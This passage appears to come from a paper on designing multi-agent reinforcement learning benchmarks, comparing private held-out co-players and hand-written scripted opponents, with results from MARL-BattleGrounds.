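A benchmark can combine the two approaches by splitting its co-players into two sets. The public set would come with checkpoints and full records, for training, debugging and reuse. The organisers would keep the second set private for official scores and publish its hashes at the start, so that anyone could later check that the co-players hadn't changed. They would release this set on a fixed date, or earlier if the host shut down, and replace it with a new one. The contest came close to this because its organisers promised to publish the hidden scenarios afterwards.

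The split protects the test only if the hidden partners differ from the public ones in more than their seeds. The contest's hidden scenarios came from the same distribution as the public ones, which the organisers suspect made overfitting easier. Making truly different partners for every round takes a lot of resources, and scores from different rounds won't be directly comparable unless the organisers rerun some old entries. Privacy can also rule out a full release, for instance if the partners imitate people who never agreed to it.

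### Scripts instead of trained networks

Hand-written co-players avoid several of these problems. A script has no weights to lose, anyone can read its rules, and a researcher can often adapt it to a larger map without training anything. A scripted opponent can also make it possible to verify that a test is winnable. MARL-BattleGrounds includes eight nearly lost positions in which a team has to win within 5 to 10 moves against a scripted opponent. Each position has a winning sequence of moves that has been checked against the script, so an agent's failure can't be explained by the position being impossible to win. With a trained opponent, the sequence would need checking again after every retraining.

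The disadvantage of scripted opponents is that learning agents may find their weaknesses and outgrow them. After 40 million training steps, all six learned teams in MARL-BattleGrounds still lost to the three scripted opponents. After 250 million steps, which took about four to seven hours on one graphics card, all six ranked above the scripted opponents, and the best team won 579 of 600 games. That team then lost all three of its games against the expert player who designed the game, so it had not become strong in general.

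Harder starting positions can keep a scripted opponent useful for longer. In the eight nearly lost positions, the nine tournament entrants won only 23 of 18,432 games, no more than luck could explain. But a published winning sequence against a deterministic script is easy to memorise, so these positions will stay informative only if researchers follow the rule against training on them.

Scripts are also poor substitutes for partners whose behaviour is hard to put into rules, such as people playing Hanabi. For simpler roles, like a prey that flees or a cleaner that helps when others do, a script may be enough. Adding a few trained co-players would show whether a team has learned the task or only how to play with the script.
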